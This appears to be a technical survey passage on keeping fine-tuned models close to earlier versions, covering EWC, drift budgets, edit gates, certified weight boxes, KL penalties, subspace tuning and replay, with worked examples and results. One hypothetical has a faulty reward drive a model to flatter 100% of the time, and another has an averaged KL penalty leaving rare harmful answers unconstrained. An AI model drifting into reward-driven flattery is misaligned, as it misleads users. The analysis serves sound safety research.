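The full method clips prediction errors at 20 times their long-run typical size, so a lasting run of large errors would raise the limit. In the team's tests, removing the clipping made almost no difference, which suggests that the results depended mostly on the choice of step size.

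The actual changes closely matched the intended ones. On three simulated robots, with eligibility traces switched off, 98% of policy changes were between 0.94 and 1.03 times the intended size. For predictions, the range was 0.88 to 1.07. The method also relied less on normalisation than the ObGD version of Stream-AC. On a simulated humanoid with all the normalisation in place, it scored 6,227 and the ObGD version scored 4,920. Without reward scaling, the scores were 5,534 and 1,011.

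Limiting how much an update changes one prediction does not limit how much it changes others. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight. For an input of 0.1 and an error of 1, changing the prediction by the intended 0.1 requires raising the weight by 1. The prediction for an input of 10 then rises by 10. Sharifnassab and colleagues suggest capping the step size at 1 as a possible safeguard. In this example, the cap would reduce the unwanted change from 10 to 1, but it would also reduce the intended change from 0.1 to 0.01.

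## How do penalties and budgets keep a model's weights near an earlier version?

A developer can limit a model's total movement by penalising its distance from an earlier version, called the anchor, or by setting a drift budget. How well this works depends largely on whether the anchor stays fixed. Many methods move it to the latest weights after each round of training, which limits the drift in each round but not the total drift.

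### The squared-distance penalty

The simplest penalty adds the squared distance from the anchor to the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + (p / 2) × squared distance from the anchor

where p sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model has one weight, and its loss on the new data is ½ × h × (weight − new optimum)², where h is the curvature. The total loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

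h × (weight − new optimum) + p × (weight − anchor) = 0

The weight therefore moves a fraction h / (h + p) of the way from the anchor to the new optimum. With h = 1 and p = 9, it moves a tenth of the way, and more training on the same data does not move it any further.

This rule is conservative but not bounded. If faulty data put the new optimum 1,000 away, the weight still moves 100. The penalty also has less effect when the new loss is steep. With h = 81, the weight moves nine tenths of the way to the new optimum.

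If the developer trains in rounds and resets the anchor to the latest weight after each one, every round moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance. After ten rounds, 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the distance remains, so the weight has moved 65% of the way. After 22 rounds it has moved 90%, whereas with a fixed anchor it would still be at 10%.

With a moving anchor, the weights follow the same rule as the running estimate, with a step size of 0.1 and each round's optimum as the observation, so they eventually absorb a lasting bias in full. With a fixed anchor, they absorb only a tenth of the bias, however long it lasts, but also only a tenth of any real change.

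### Elastic weight consolidation

An equal penalty on every weight also restricts weights that the old skills hardly use. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises each weight according to its importance F for the old task:

total loss = loss on new task + sum over weights of (p / 2) × F × (weight − anchor)²

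A common way to estimate F is to take the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on each old example, square it, and average the squares. If the model already does the old task well, this average approximates the curvature of the old loss. The penalty then substitutes for the old data, so the developer no longer needs to keep it.

A network with two weights shows the benefit. Suppose both weights are 0 after the old task, and the old loss has a curvature of 9 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The new loss is lowest when both weights are 1 and has a curvature of 1 for each, so it starts at 1.

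| Penalty | First weight | Second weight | Rise in old loss | Remaining new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4.55 | 0 |
| Equal, with p = 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| EWC, with p = 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

EWC penalizes changes to the first weight as strongly as the equal penalty does, but barely penalizes changes to the second. With EWC, the model learns three times as much of the new task as it does with the equal penalty, and its loss on the old task is slightly higher.

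Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network on handwritten digits and shuffled the pixels differently for each task. Plain gradient descent forgot the first task, and a penalty applied equally to all weights kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC did well on both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found that EWC led to much less forgetting, with slightly slower learning of new tasks.

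Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sequences of ten Atari games, counting human-level play as 1 point per game. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. A network trained with EWC learned several games, though it did less well than ten separate networks. Poor estimates of the weights' importance may be one reason. When the team added noise only to weights that supposedly had no effect on the output, the score fell about as much as when they spread the noise according to estimated importance. They concluded that they had been overconfident in treating some weights as unimportant.

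Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies another flaw in the estimates. When a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to that answer's score is −0.5, but at a probability of 0.99 it is only −0.01. Since EWC squares the slopes, the first example can count 2,500 times as much as the second. The skills a model has learned best therefore get the least protection, and mislabelled examples with a high loss can dominate the estimates. Wiest's correction divides out the size of each example's slope. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, by 2.0 percentage points over ordinary EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

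SI (synaptic intelligence) measures a weight's importance by how much it contributed to lowering the loss during training, while MAS (memory aware synapses) measures it by how strongly the outputs respond to that weight. According to *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026), earlier work found that both measures are closely related to the square root of EWC's importance measure.

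### Where to put the anchor after several tasks

With three or more tasks, a developer could keep a separate anchor for each one. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that this counts the early tasks more than once. Suppose a single weight has its optimum at 0 for task A, 1 for task B and 2 for task C, and each task's loss has a curvature of 1. The best compromise across all three tasks is 1. Training on A sets the weight to 0, and training on B with a penalty of strength 1 around 0 then moves it to 0.5.

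If training on C uses one anchor at 0 and another at 0.5, each with strength 1, the weight ends at 0.83. The value 0.5 already reflects task A, so the anchor at 0 counts A's data twice. Huszár proposes keeping only the latest anchor and adding up the importances. With one anchor at 0.5 and strength 2, the weight ends at exactly 1.

A moving anchor can therefore preserve old information if the penalty grows with each task. In this example, the weight after n tasks is the plain average of their optima, so the method also has the drawback of a 1/n step size. The total movement still has no fixed limit. If the penalty starts at 9 and grows by 1 per round, ten rounds with the same new optimum move the weight 53% of the way to that optimum, and a hundred rounds move it 92% of the way.

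*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) uses a single accumulated penalty of this kind with LoRA. Researchers still have to find the right strength by experiment. *GAIN* (2026) trained GPT-2 Large on several kinds of text in turn and varied the strength of EWC. At a strength of 1,000, the model got 3.3% worse on earlier kinds of text. At 100,000, it got 11.7% better on them but improved by 14.7% on the text it was learning, down from more than 17.3% at weaker settings.

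Weight penalties alone do poorly when a language model has to memorise many separate facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained a model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. Plain fine-tuning retained 1.2% of the answers on average, and the best single method of any type retained 8.1%. Combining a weight penalty with an output penalty, practice on generated imitations of old examples, and a fresh LoRA adapter for each set increased retention to 34.9%. Most of the gain came from the practice and the fresh adapters.

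### A penalty that adjusts to a budget

A fixed penalty strength has to suit every task and every stage of training. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, instead set a drift budget and let the optimizer adjust the strength. They tested it on image models with LoRA or a similar small set of trainable parameters. After each task, the optimizer stores the latest values of these parameters as the new anchor. Each step of training on the next task then works as follows:

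1. The optimizer adds 2 × m × (weights − anchor) to the ordinary gradient, where m is an adjustable multiplier, and Adam takes a step with the result.
2. It measures the new distance from the anchor.
3. If the distance is more than 5% over the budget, m rises by 0.03 times the excess in squared distance, plus 0.03 times the average excess so far in this task.
4. If the distance is more than 5% under the budget, m falls by a percentage that grows with the gap. At half the lower threshold it falls by about 4% per step, so it halves in 17 steps.
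5. Between the two thresholds, m stays the same.

The optimizer sets the budget from the lengths of its steps near the end of the first task, when no penalty applies. If all those steps are equally long, the budget equals ten step lengths, the distance that 100 steps in random directions typically cover.

The budget is a soft limit. In one run with a budget of 0.203, the distance rose sharply above the budget after each task change the team examined, then fell as m increased. By the end of each task, it was between 0.08 and 0.10. Under plain Adam, the distance levelled off at 5 to 16 times the budget.

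### From distance to correct answers

Distance in weights matters only if it affects what the model does. Li and colleagues connect the two through the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They assume that, near the anchor, no class score changes by more than C times the distance moved. The correct score can then fall by at most C × distance, while a rival's score can rise by at most the same amount, so

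loss of margin ≤ 2 × C × distance from the anchor

With C = 2 and a distance of 0.1, the margin can fall by at most 0.4. An image with a margin of 0.5 keeps its correct label, while one with a margin of 0.3 might lose it.

The proof covers classifiers whose scores come directly from the model's internal representation of the image, not from a separately trained final layer. It gives no value for C. Li and colleagues estimated C from score changes at the end of each pass through the data, then checked the bound at points in between. The bound held at all the points they show within the budget. This supports the assumption for those runs but doesn't guarantee it for new images or further training.

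The guarantee also covers only changes since the anchor last moved. If ten tasks each move the weights by 0.1 in the same direction, and C stays at 2, the margins from before the first task can fall by 4. After 99 such tasks, the weights could be 9.9 from the first anchor if every move is in the same direction, but are typically about 1 away if the directions are random.

### Results over 100 tasks

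In the longest test, Li and colleagues divided ImageNet-R into 100 tasks with two new kinds of object each. At the end, the model had to choose among all 200 kinds without knowing which task an image came from. The table compares ordinary Adam with their optimizer, using the same LoRA adapter, and with joint training, which uses the data from all tasks at once:

| Images | Tasks | Adam | Li and colleagues' optimizer | Joint training |
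|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 100 | 0.66% | 73.12% | 79.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 1.30% | 88.77% | 92.32% |
| ImageNet-A-100 | 50 | 1.25% | 62.34% | 72.68% |

Adam's result on ImageNet-R is barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A-100, the two optimizers used different batch sizes, so the budget may not explain the whole difference. But the gap was just as large on CIFAR-100, where they used the same batch size.

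Adam did less badly with short learned prompts in place of LoRA, reaching 68.01% on the 100-task stream, compared with 72.99% for the team's optimizer. The best earlier LoRA method scored 72.54%, which is too close to 73.12% to establish a difference given how much its score varied between runs, but it trained about 80 times as many parameters.

The budget also preserved skills outside the training stream. Li and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Its accuracy on a separate set of food photographs fell from 88.4% to 58.7% with Adam but was 88.6% with the budget.

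They compared the adjustable multiplier with two simpler rules on ImageNet-A-100 to find out whether it mattered. One used a constant coefficient for the squared distance. The other, hard projection, took each Adam step and then moved the weights straight back to the edge of the budget if they had crossed it. All three rules reset the anchor after every task.

| Rule | Setting | Final accuracy | Average forgetting |
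|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Coefficient 0.1 | 36.1% | 55.9 points |
| Fixed penalty | Coefficient 1 | 56.4% | 11.1 points |
| Fixed penalty | Coefficient 10 | 52.2% | 11.1 points |
| Hard projection | Budget 0.03 | 54.6% | 21.1 points |
| Hard projection | Budget 0.3 | 28.9% | 61.7 points |
| Adjustable multiplier | Automatic budget | 62.3% | 12.1 points |

The best fixed penalty came within six points of the self-adjusting rule, but finding it required a search. The same coefficient of 1 reached only 38.8% on ImageNet-R, where the self-adjusting rule reached 73.1%. Hard projection is the only one of the three methods that guarantees a maximum distance for each task, yet it did worse than the soft limit at every budget tested. This is probably because Adam can keep pushing the weights against a hard limit and end the task at the edge of the budget, while the soft limit lets the weights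 move far at first and then draws them back well inside it.

EWC trained with Adam reached 0.62% on the 100-task stream, no better than Adam alone. Adding EWC to the budget lowered the result from 73.1% to 71.6%. Storing 2,000 old examples and training on them again raised it to 75.8%.

Forgetting slowed over the stream of tasks even though the anchor moved. In one run it averaged 4.2 points after 10 tasks, 8.6 after 50 and 9.9 after 100, and the oldest third of the tasks had lost no more than the middle third. But the data were clean and came from a single collection, and nothing pushed the model in the same wrong direction in every task. The resetting anchor would offer little protection against a lasting bias of that kind.

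The method also requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins. An online learner with a continuous stream of data would have to reset its anchor on some other schedule. Li and colleagues did not test text generation, training of all the weights, or calibration.

### Testing each edit before accepting it

A developer can also finish an update, test it and only then decide whether to keep it. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, built such a gate for language models; despite the name, it is unrelated to Li and colleagues' optimizer. Each proposed edit is a LoRA adapter that teaches the model something new. Before merging it, the gate tests the edited model on questions from earlier edits and computes one of three measures:

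- the drop in the share of correct answers
- the loss of confidence, measured as the extra bits per token the edited model needs to encode its own answers
- the KL divergence from the model before the edit, also in bits per token

If the measure exceeds the budget, the gate shrinks the edit by multiplying the adapter's effect by a factor between 0.1 and 1. It searches for the largest factor that passes and rejects the edit if none does.

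Hoy and Celik applied eight edits in a row to Qwen2.5-7B and repeated this 12 times for each gate. The first edit went through unchecked, since there were no earlier ones to protect, which left 84 decisions per gate. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the unedited model to the final one:

| Measure | Budget per edit | Change in accuracy | Edits shrunk | Edits rejected | Total KL divergence |
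|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 10 points | +4.1 points | 33 | 0 | 1.46 bits |
| Correct answers | 7 points | +5.0 points | 41 | 0 | 1.39 bits |
| Confidence | 0.08 bits | +2.7 points | 50 | 0 | 1.35 bits |
| Confidence | 0.06 bits | +1.8 points | 59 | 2 | 1.84 bits |
| KL divergence | 0.7 bits | +1.9 points | 15 | 9 | 1.56 bits |
| KL divergence | 0.5 bits | −2.5 points | 25 | 17 | 1.46 bits |

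Hoy and Celik report a 40% cumulative improvement for the best gate, but that figure is the sum of eight gains that average 5.0 points each. Testing correct answers directly seems to have worked best, although the standard error at each step was about 5 to 10 points, too large to rank the gates with confidence. The experiment also can't show how much forgetting the gates prevented, because Hoy and Celik compared them with an unedited model, not with the same edits made without a gate.

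The KL gate again shows that small changes can add up when the anchor moves. It allowed up to 0.7 bits of divergence per edit, and the average divergence between successive models never exceeded 0.46 bits, but the final model was 1.56 bits from the original. Some of that divergence came from the first edit, which was not checked. Similarly, a gate that allows each edit to lower accuracy by 7 points could let seven edits lower it by 49. Comparing every candidate with the original model as well would prevent this.

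When a model passes a test after an edit, the result applies only to that edit and those questions. The test doesn't measure other abilities, and a small set of questions gives only a rough estimate even of the knowledge it samples.

### Certifying a region of weights

A developer can look for a region in which every setting of the weights is acceptable, instead of testing each update. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) use a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. As long as the developer moves each weight that leaves the box back to the nearest limit, any update is acceptable, whatever data or training method produced it.

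Certifying a box of allowed weights means calculating the range of outputs those weights can produce. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by two weights, currently 2 and 3. If each weight may move by 0.1, an input of 1 gives an output between 1.9 × 2.9 = 5.51 and 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51. If any output above 5 is correct, the whole box is safe for this input. For a classifier, an example counts as correct only if the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class.

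This gives a minimum accuracy on a particular set of examples. To extend it to the old task as a whole, the developer subtracts an allowance for sampling error:

√( log(1 / β) / (2 × N) )

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points, so a certified 90% becomes 86.1%. The examples must be independent draws from the old task's data. They also must not have helped to choose the box, since a box fitted to particular examples will look safer on them than it is. If users later start asking different kinds of questions, the guarantee no longer applies to what they ask.

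When a model learns several tasks, its weights must stay inside every task's box. If a weight may lie between 1 and 3 for the first task and between 2 and 5 for the second, it must stay between 2 and 3. The first task's guarantee therefore never weakens, unlike one tied to a moving anchor, but the room for learning can only shrink. Stored examples from the old tasks can help because the developer can use them to compute a new box around the current weights.

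Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their search for the largest box tended to widen the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, so a large box isn't necessarily useful. In a test with handwritten digits, a small network whose weights had to stay in such a box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Fixing the 5% of weights most important to the first task and searching for a box in the others raised this to about 39%. Accuracy reached 73% when a small sample of the second task's data guided the choice of box, but an online learner usually can't get such a sample in advance.

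Training with the box on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute it, compared with 16 seconds for plain gradient descent.

Depth is a larger obstacle because the calculation treats quantities as independent even when they depend on the same weights. If a hidden value lies between 5 and 7 and the network subtracts it from itself, the result is always 0, but the calculated range is −2 to 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so in a deep network the certified limits on the early layers can become too tight to allow any learning.

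In their experiments on hate speech detection and sentiment analysis, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoided this problem by training only a single linear layer on the fixed outputs of larger models from OpenAI and other companies. They obtained useful lower limits on accuracy for the original task, and accuracy on the new task was often close to that of EWC. These certificates cover the small classifier but not changes to the language model underneath.

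A box can also rule out harmless updates. The toy network computes the same function with weights (6, 1) as with (2, 3), but a box around (2, 3) that guarantees outputs between 5.51 and 6.51 excludes (6, 1).

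## Is it better to limit change in the outputs or in the weights?

Change in a model's outputs predicts forgetting better than change in its weights. But penalizing output change does not always reduce forgetting, and restricting the direction of weight changes worked better in recent experiments. How well any limit protects an old skill also depends on whether the developer measures the change on prompts that use that skill.

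### What a small KL value guarantees

A KL penalty adds the divergence from the anchor to the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × KL divergence from the anchor

where λ sets the strength. In reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts the same term from the reward. Unlike a squared-distance penalty, a KL penalty ignores weight changes that leave the outputs alone.

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL value into a limit on probabilities. If two models' answers to a prompt have a KL divergence of K (in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give), the probability of any event differs between them by at most

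√(K / 2)

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 0.1. If the anchor refuses a request 95% of the time, the new model must refuse it at least 85% of the time. The limit can be close to the actual change. In the earlier example of two answers that moved from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence of 0.37 gives a limit of 0.43, and the actual change was 0.40.

For rare events, a small absolute change can still be a large relative one. At 0.02 nats from the anchor, the probability of a harmful answer can rise from 0.1% to about 1.2%. The KL divergence must also cover the whole answer. Developers often quote it per token, but an answer's divergence is the sum over its tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer can reach 2 nats, where Pinsker's inequality only limits the change in a probability to at most 1, which rules out nothing.

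An average over mostly common prompts protects rare ones even less. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a request for dangerous instructions, and the model changes only on those prompts. An average of 0.02 nats then allows 20 nats on each of them, which is enough for the new model to always give an answer that the anchor gave about twice in a billion attempts. If the data used to compute the penalty contain no such prompts, the penalty sets no limit on them at all.

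In *CRAFT*, Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) use Pinsker's inequality to bound forgetting. If a score lies between 0 and 1, its average on an old task can change by at most the square root of half the average KL divergence on that task's prompts. They point out that a penalty computed on the new task's prompts does not provide this guarantee.

### Which kind of change predicts forgetting?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) nevertheless found that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting well. It compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. They then tested Qwen on six unrelated benchmarks and OpenVLA on opening and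 closing drawers.

Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left the earlier skills nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but degraded the earlier skills much more.

To look for a cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so "4" was a correct answer to a picture of a 2. They first trained it on digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

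| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, scaled by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, ordinary distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

In some runs the model's weights changed a lot and it did not forget, while in others it forgot after a small change. For the language models, KL(base‖new) on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why divergence on a new task should damage performance on old ones, and they did not test the largest models.

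*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relation. Across its models, methods and tasks, KL and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the variation. KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on its own earlier answers lost 14 points on other tasks after general-knowledge training, with a KL of 3, and 19.5 points after training on arithmetic puzzles, with a KL of 896. These KL values are so far apart that a developer could hardly choose one KL budget for both kinds of training.

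### Why on-policy training stays close

On-policy training changes the probabilities of answers that the model already gives. Suppose the task is to answer with any even digit when shown a picture of a 2, and the base model answers "2" with a probability of 30%, "4" with 20% and odd digits with 50%. If training removes the odd digits and keeps the ratio of "2" to "4", their probabilities become 60% and 40%. The divergence from the base model, KL(new‖base), is then log 2, or 0.69. Supervised training on data where the label is always "4" also gives perfect accuracy, but the divergence is log 5, or 1.61.

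Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping the balance in this way gives the smallest possible KL(new‖base) for a model that is always correct. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to that solution. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains the tendency but does not guarantee it.

RL's Razor also tested the idea directly. For each picture, it computed the correct output distribution closest to the original model's, then drew labels from that distribution for supervised training. This "oracle" training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The result is stronger evidence than the correlation because the experiment deliberately changed the target distribution and forgetting fell. In another test, supervised training on a reinforcement-trained model's answers preserved old skills about as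 well as reinforcement learning itself, so the algorithm seems to matter less than the answers it trains on.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training by penalising wrong answers. To check whether this explained the result, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods. The two on-policy methods stayed close to the base model and the two that used fixed answers moved further away, whether or not they used negative examples.

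Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic puzzles, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by 0.5 points.

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers limits forgetting only if the answers are fairly recent. When Chen, Razin and colleagues collected the answers once, before training, the model still forgot a lot. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, two Qwen models forgot little or nothing. This takes less compute than generating new answers at every step.

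On-policy training limits drift implicitly but sets no maximum. It favours the closest model that earns the reward, however far away that model is. If a faulty reward function rewards only flattery, and the base model flatters 1% of the time, the closest model that always earns the reward flatters 100% of the time and diverges from the base model by 4.6 nats. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from the starting point.

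### Does a KL penalty reduce forgetting?

Even if divergence predicts forgetting, penalising it may not help much. When Chen, Razin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 0.05 and with none, the trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. This fits the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained without a penalty. On-policy training had already kept the models close to their starting points, so a penalty could add little.

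Supervised fine-tuning should give a penalty more to do. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on finance and science questions with a penalty on KL(new‖base). Earlier skills are an average over five benchmarks, on which the original model scored 78.0:

| Penalty strength | Finance accuracy | Earlier skills after finance | Science accuracy | Earlier skills after science |
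|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 | not run | not run |
| 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 | 81.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 | 79.7 | 60.1 |
| 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 | 75.9 | 64.3 |

The penalty slowed learning and did not reliably protect against forgetting. This is consistent with the finding that KL predicts forgetting, because the divergence at the end of training depends on the training answers, the update rule and the penalty, and the penalty may have the weakest effect of the three.

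For example, suppose every training example gives the answer B, to which the base model assigns 20% probability. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the new model assigns 99.98% to B, so the penalty has almost no effect. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at 58%, so the penalty prevents much of the learning. The oracle labels avoid this conflict because they already match the base model as closely as correct labels can.

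The penalty may also have been applied to the wrong kind of answers. It measured how far the models diverged on finance or science questions, while much of the damage appeared in programming and in following instructions. The comparison gives accuracies but not the divergence under each penalty, so we can't tell these explanations apart. Neither explains why earlier skills ended up even lower after finance training with the strongest penalty than with none.

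The failure isn't universal either. Hossen and colleagues kept Llama-3.2-1B's weights frozen and trained one small set of edits to its internal activations on eight tasks in turn. A KL penalty towards the previous state cut average forgetting from 33.1 to 12.8 points. Unlike the experiment on Qwen3-8B, this one penalised KL(anchor‖new), moved the anchor after each task, and measured forgetting of the eight tasks rather than of general skills. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

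### Restricting the direction of weight changes

Chavan and colleagues instead restrict where each update can go. A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, and a singular value decomposition splits this mapping into pairs of input and output directions. An input along one pair's input direction comes out along its output direction, multiplied by a strength called the singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) has one strong direction, with singular value 10, and one weak direction, with singular value 0.1.

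Their method, Subspace Tuning, freezes the strongest 99% of directions in each matrix and applies

allowed update = (I − U × Uᵀ) × proposed update × (I − V × Vᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, and U and V hold the strong output and input directions. If the optimizer proposes adding rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) to the small matrix above, only the 4 survives. The 1 and the 3 would change the response to the strong input, and the 2 would let the weak input affect the strong output.

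This leaves only 41 free input directions and 41 free output directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so an update can vary in 41 × 41 = 1,681 independent ways. LoRA at rank 8 would train 65,536 numbers for the same matrix.

Each matrix's response to its strong input directions stays exactly the same. This guarantee covers individual matrices but not the model's answers, and it doesn't limit the size of a change. In the example, the surviving 4 makes the weak response 41 times as strong. Biased data could still push a model far in the free directions.

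### Why the projection must come last

With plain gradient descent, removing the protected component from the gradient also removes it from the weight update. This fails with Adam because dividing each gradient entry by its recent typical size can change the update's direction. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1), which has no component along it. If the typical sizes are 1 and 0.5, Adam's update is proportional to (1, −2), which does have a component along (1, 1).

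Chavan and colleagues measured the effect by teaching a small Qwen model eight short facts. They then checked its loss on four unrelated sentences:

| What they projected | Share of the weight change outside the free directions | Rise in loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and the applied step | 0% | 3.28 |
| The applied step only | 0% | 0.13 |

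Projecting both the gradient and the step kept the weight change entirely within the free directions, but it did more damage than projecting the gradient alone. Adam received only the small part of the gradient left after projection, so it probably divided by numbers that were too small and took steps that were too large. How much a model forgets evidently depends on more than the direction of the weight change.

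### An earlier subspace method

Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, had already used singular directions to protect old knowledge. They freeze more directions in layers whose outputs closely resemble their inputs, because they think these layers mainly preserve information. Their projection removes only the part of the gradient that links strong inputs to strong outputs. In the two-by-two example, it would remove the 1 and keep the 2, 3 and 4.

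They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes meeting summaries, code completion and arithmetic. With their method, the model finished with an average accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 41.3% for O-LoRA, an earlier method that keeps the tasks' LoRA updates apart. But it forgot slightly more, 7.1 points against 6.2, so the higher accuracy came from better learning. The abstract describes forgetting as near-negligible, which doesn't fit this result.

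Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 47.7% on general knowledge but fell from 26.1% to 7.7% on school mathematics problems. Nayak and colleagues note that other methods have the same problem and suggest training on worked reasoning to reduce it.

### Results of Subspace Tuning

Chavan and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, training it separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. OPLoRA restricts a LoRA adapter to the weaker directions. The figures are averages over the four subjects:

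| Method | Accuracy on the new subject | Earlier skills |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| Nayak and colleagues' method | 77.9 | 54.9 |
| OPLoRA | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| Subspace Tuning, fixed directions | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Subspace Tuning, new directions every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

When the strong directions stayed fixed, the model learned as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its earlier skills fell by 1.4 points instead of 43.4. Recalculating the directions every ten steps improved learning but weakened the protection of earlier skills, as other moving anchors do.

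Part of the advantage over OPLoRA comes from protecting more directions. The table uses OPLoRA's published settings, which freeze at most 128 directions. When Chavan and colleagues had it freeze 99%, its score on earlier skills rose to about 73, closing roughly 60% of the gap.

The restriction also kept the outputs closer to the original model's. On general text from Wikipedia, the divergence was two to four times smaller than with the same training recipes without the restriction. In these experiments, limiting the weights controlled output change and preserved old skills, while the output penalty did not preserve them.

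The benefit of fixing directions depended on the model and the task. After five passes through the science data with fixed directions, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models each lost 0.9 points on earlier skills, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 8.0. On the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method helped with tool use and medicine. For science it needed a looser setting that froze 90% of directions, and even then the model retained no more of its earlier skills than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

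Ordinary fine-tuning may also perform better than the main comparison suggests, because both methods used the same step size, which wasn't tuned for either. When Chavan and colleagues varied the step size on finance questions, ordinary fine-tuning learned the new task best at the smallest one. They leave a comparison with both methods fully tuned to future work.

### Replaying the model's own answers

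Instead of penalising change on the new task, a developer can keep training on old prompts. Ordinary replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the old prompts but replace the stored answers with the model's own:

1. After each task, the current model answers prompts from all the tasks so far.
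2. A scoring rule, such as accuracy or similarity to a reference answer, ranks the answers.
3. The best ones join the training data for the next task.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TRACE. Each task has 5,000 examples, so a 1% replay budget means only 50 replayed answers in each round. Self-distillation in this table uses no replay and adds a KL penalty for diverging from a teacher copy of the model.

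| Method | Final accuracy | Average forgetting | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0 | 13.9 points | 59.2 |
| Ordinary replay, 1% | 62.6 | 4.3 points | 59.7 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 1.0 point | 27.8 |
| On-policy replay, 1% | 65.5 | 2.3 points | 63.8 |

Self-distillation caused the least forgetting, but the model hardly learned to summarise meetings. Its training loss also stalled on code completion and on simplifying German news. All three tasks require large changes from the original model. On-policy replay does not directly limit how far the new task can move the model, so models trained with it learned these tasks normally. For the same reason, the paper's theoretical bound covers only the replayed examples and cannot guarantee that the whole update is small.

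At a 10% budget, on-policy replay had a smaller advantage over ordinary replay. Forgetting was 0.65 points with on-policy replay and 1.37 points with ordinary replay, but final accuracies were nearly equal, at 65.9% and 66.1% respectively.

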